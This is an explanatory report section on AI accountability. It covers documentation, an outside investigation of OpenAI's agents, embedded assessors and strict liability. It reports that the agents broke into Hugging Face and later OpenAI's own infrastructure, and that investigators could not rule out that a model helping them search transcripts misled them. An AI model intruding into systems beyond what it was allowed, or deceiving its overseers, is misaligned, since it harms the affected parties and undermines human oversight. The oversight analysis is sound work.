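Documentation that was accurate when written may be wrong after the system's next update. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that practitioners find it hard to maintain documentation while models change quickly, and that it is often unclear whose job that is.

Software can record a version number or a setting with almost no effort from the team, but a person has to explain why the team chose one design over another. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the entries most useful for managing risk may therefore be the most likely to go out of date.

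Outdated documentation matters more to some readers than to others. A bank choosing a model today could be harmed by relying on last year's model card. An investigator who wants to know why the vendor released its search tool in January needs the record as it stood then, and has a problem only if someone has overwritten or discarded it. Comments collected by NTIA proposed keeping records after a system's retirement for periods ranging from three years (a law firm) to at least seven (a group of music organisations).

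### Does documenting change what developers do?

Documentation might still be worth the effort if writing it made developers more careful, as Gebru and colleagues hoped when they designed datasheets. Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society group, looked for evidence of this in 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies. They found little that directly links documentation to better outcomes. Of the 51 publications they list, 26 only demonstrate that the form can be filled in for an example, and seven studied practitioners in their workplaces.

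In one of the laboratory studies, some practitioners received documentation for a dataset and others did not. Those with documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but those without it often raised similar concerns once the researcher asked. The documentation and the question both worked as reminders, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan.

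Knowing what to do may not help staff who cannot change the product. In an ethnographic study, people who worked on data labels recognised that racial identity is complicated, but their organisation still sorted people into mutually exclusive categories because the business required it. Results were more encouraging when documentation was part of making a decision. In a study of Wikipedia communities, members who discussed competing values while documenting a model made better-informed decisions about its design and use. Another study found that people made fewer errors and noted more ethical issues when the documentation form was built into the tools they already used.

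Later research shows that documentation has become more common. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, studies from 2018 to 2022 frequently found no such documentation, while more recent ones describe standard procedures, designated staff and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Developers still choose what to document, though. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* cites interviews in which they were selective about which ethical issues they mentioned.

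These findings are about how much developers write, and a company can write more without making its product safer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical mechanisms such as audit logs, provenance records and automatic release checks. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested it under realistic conditions. The mechanisms rarely connected warnings from a running system to a person who had to answer for them. On the present evidence, documentation is most likely to change conduct when the writer has the authority to act on a problem or expects someone else to ask about it.

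### What an investigator needs besides the file

The investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026 shows how much an outside inquiry can depend on a company's consent, even when the company cooperates. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table compares the terms of their investigation with what METR had said such investigations need, according to The Decoder.

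| What METR had asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of one model, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by keyword searches, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board |
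| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope. A forum that accepts such limits can report what the agents did, but not whether the company took enough care.

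OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

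The return visits led the investigators to substantially revise their report. OpenAI had planned for two days and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, but after the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a larger set. To check how complete the new set was without direct access to OpenAI's systems, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They estimated that the set covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

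No human could have read all this material in six days. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them computing credits. They used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have AI agents search the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

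Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, requires the state where an air accident happens to open an investigation, and entitles the lead investigator to unhampered access to the wreckage and other relevant material. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, but they cannot decide which questions the Board asks or edit its findings.

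These investigators work to prevent accidents and leave courts and regulators to decide who must pay or lose a licence. American law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be candid. An AI investigator could also concentrate on causes if another body had the power to impose consequences.

Embedded assessors have a different advantage in being present before anything goes wrong. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though Anthropic can require some redactions.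 In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

Assessors who sit near the staff can ask about a decision while people still remember it, but that closeness also draws criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

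Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which partly address the complaint by giving METR the right to publish without a veto. The point about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic has ignored a serious risk but can't make the company act.

### Audits, testing and strict liability

Other accountability tools rely less on what a company writes about itself. They would settle different parts of the mortgage case.

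| Tool | Internal records it needs | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the vendor's procedures | Many | Whether the vendor followed its own rules for releases | Whether those rules were good enough |
| Outside testing | Few | How often the search returns the wrong person's report today | Who knew about the fault, and what the version used in March did |
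| Strict liability | Few, mainly to prove that the system caused the harm | Who compensates the applicant | Why the fault occurred and how to repair it |

An audit of procedures depends on documentation more than the other two do. Winecoff and Bogen note that analysing an AI system cannot show how an organisation governs it. An auditor who wants to know whether the vendor reviewed its waivers has to see the waivers and the minutes.

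Testers can start with the product. OpenAI describes its independent laboratory assessments as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For the mortgage system, a tester might submit 200 invented applicants with common names to a test copy of the credit bureau's database. If the system fetched the wrong report for 12 of them, its error rate on such names would be about 6%, regardless of what was in the vendor's file. The tester would need the vendor's permission or a legal power to run the test, but would not need the vendor's internal history. Somebody would still have to read the waiver to learn that the head of product had postponed this same test.

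Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. The applicant would not have to find the waiver or prove that the operations manager ignored a warning. The lender would also have a financial reason to prevent errors. If the wrong reports caused 50 refusals a year and the lender paid 5,000 in compensation for each, it would pay 250,000 a year, so an address check that cost 40,000 a year would be worth buying.

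That incentive depends on people discovering they have a claim. If only one in twenty refused applicants learned that the lender had used somebody else's debts, the annual bill would fall to 12,500, and the lender would save money by leaving the search as it was. Strict liability doesn't require most of the vendor's internal records, but the applicant must still be able to see which credit report the lender used.
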